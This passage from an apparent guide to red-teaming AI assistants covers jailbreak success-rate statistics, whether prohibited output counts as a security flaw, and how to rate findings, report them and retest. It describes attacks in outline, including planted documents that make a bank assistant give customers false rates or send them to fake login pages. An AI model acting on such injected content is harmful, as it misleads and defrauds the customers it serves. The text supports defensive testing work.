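With only 12 successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.0%, which puts the probability of at least one success in 100 tries between about 27% and 65%.

These calculations assume that all attempts have the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose the 2,000 runs consisted of 200 prompts, each sent ten times. One prompt might have worked all ten times, another twice, and the other 198 never. The average would still be 0.6%, but an attacker who had the first prompt could expect it to work nearly every time.

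The bank's problem would then be very different than if every prompt occasionally succeeded. An attacker can share a reliable prompt or, if it works from a planted document, use it against every customer whose question retrieves that document. A reliable failure may also be easier to fix, because the developers can reproduce it and see which component fails. A failure that occurs once in 170 attempts, with no obvious pattern, is harder to diagnose.

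Testers should therefore report the results for each prompt as well as the average, and send the successful prompts again many more times. Two successes in ten tries could be luck, though ten in ten could not plausibly be. If every prompt had a true success rate of 0.6%, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one of the 200 succeeded twice or more. IMDA also recommends looking at the best and worst scores over repeated runs, and breaking down the results by attack technique.

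### Is prohibited text a security vulnerability?

Once people have confirmed a finding, the operator has to decide how serious it is and who must fix it. A leak of another customer's records clearly belongs with the security team. People agree less about an answer that contains prohibited text but gives the attacker no access.

Microsoft rates flaws in AI systems by their effect on security. Its existing severity scale already covered many of these flaws when it announced its AI scale (Microsoft, 2023). For example, stealing a model through badly configured storage is information disclosure, and a flaw that makes the model respond slowly is a denial of service. The AI scale has a category called "inference manipulation" for attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. Microsoft bases the severity of these attacks on their security impact and also considers how easy they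 are to exploit. It assesses content-related issues separately.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have also made this distinction. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying that model safety problems are not discrete bugs that a developer can fix directly. In August 2024, Anthropic invited researchers to earn rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, but through a programme devoted to model safety.

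The argument for keeping text out of the security process is that a user who gets a rude poem or a banned recipe on their own screen has not gained access to other customers' accounts or information. The same text may also be available elsewhere. There is often no single fault to repair, because another wording of the prompt may work as well. Investigating every offensive sentence could also delay a security team's response to a report of leaked files.

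The opposing argument is that the attacker got around a control the operator installed, which security teams would call a vulnerability in any other product. Some text is dangerous in itself, such as a workable plan for an attack. A bypass that produces only text today may also control actions later, once the assistant can submit forms or make payments. And a finding handled outside the security process may have no owner, deadline or retest. OWASP's top-ranked risk includes prompt injections that produce harmful content, which supports this side.

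Much of this dispute is about which team handles a report, and both sides can accept that a harmful answer needs fixing. For an operator, it is more useful to ask who receives the answer. A user who coaxes the bank's assistant into giving a false interest rate already knows that the answer is unreliable. But if a stranger's document makes the assistant give the same false rate to every customer, an outsider has tampered with the bank's information, which is a security flaw even under a strict definition.

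An operator can rate each finding on the harm it could cause, the number of people it could reach, the access an attacker needs and how reliably the attack works. The bank might give a low rating to an off-topic poem that one user obtained after 300 attempts, and a high rating to a planted document that reliably sends customers to a fake login page. A reliable jailbreak that produces money-laundering advice could also get a high rating because of the harm it enables, even if the security team passes it to the content team.

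### The report and the retest

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It should include the versions of the model, system prompt, guardrails and corpus, the number of prompts and runs, what the attackers knew, how long they tried, and how often the judge was wrong. It should give results separately for each prohibited output and technique, alongside the rate of wrongly refused questions. Working attacks belong in a restricted appendix, because not everyone who needs the success rates needs the prompts.

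IMDA warns against relying on a passing score alone, because an application that scores 99% may fail dangerously on the other 1%. It recommends reading the failures before deciding whether to release the product. Reading them can also reveal a faulty test, such as a judge model that marks good answers as bad.

After a repair, the testers should send the original attack again many times, then try variations that the developers have not seen. If they use only the original wording, they cannot tell a real repair from a filter that recognises one sentence. Even if every attempt fails, the true success rate could still be above zero, as with the 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat. The testers also need to repeat the ordinary questions, because IMDA cautions that changing the system prompt to fix one kind of failure may cause another.

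IMDA recommends repeating the full set of tests after a significant change to the model, system prompt, design or connected systems. Scheduled reviews can use a smaller selection of tests, with more frequent checks where out-of-date information could be dangerous. User complaints may reveal subjects the original tests missed.

The operator should keep the old prompts and the copy of the corpus when adding new prompts. If both the assistant and the tests change, a lower success rate could mean that the defences improved or that the new attacks were weaker. Running the old tests on the new version distinguishes between these explanations, while running the new tests can reveal weaknesses that the old ones could not.
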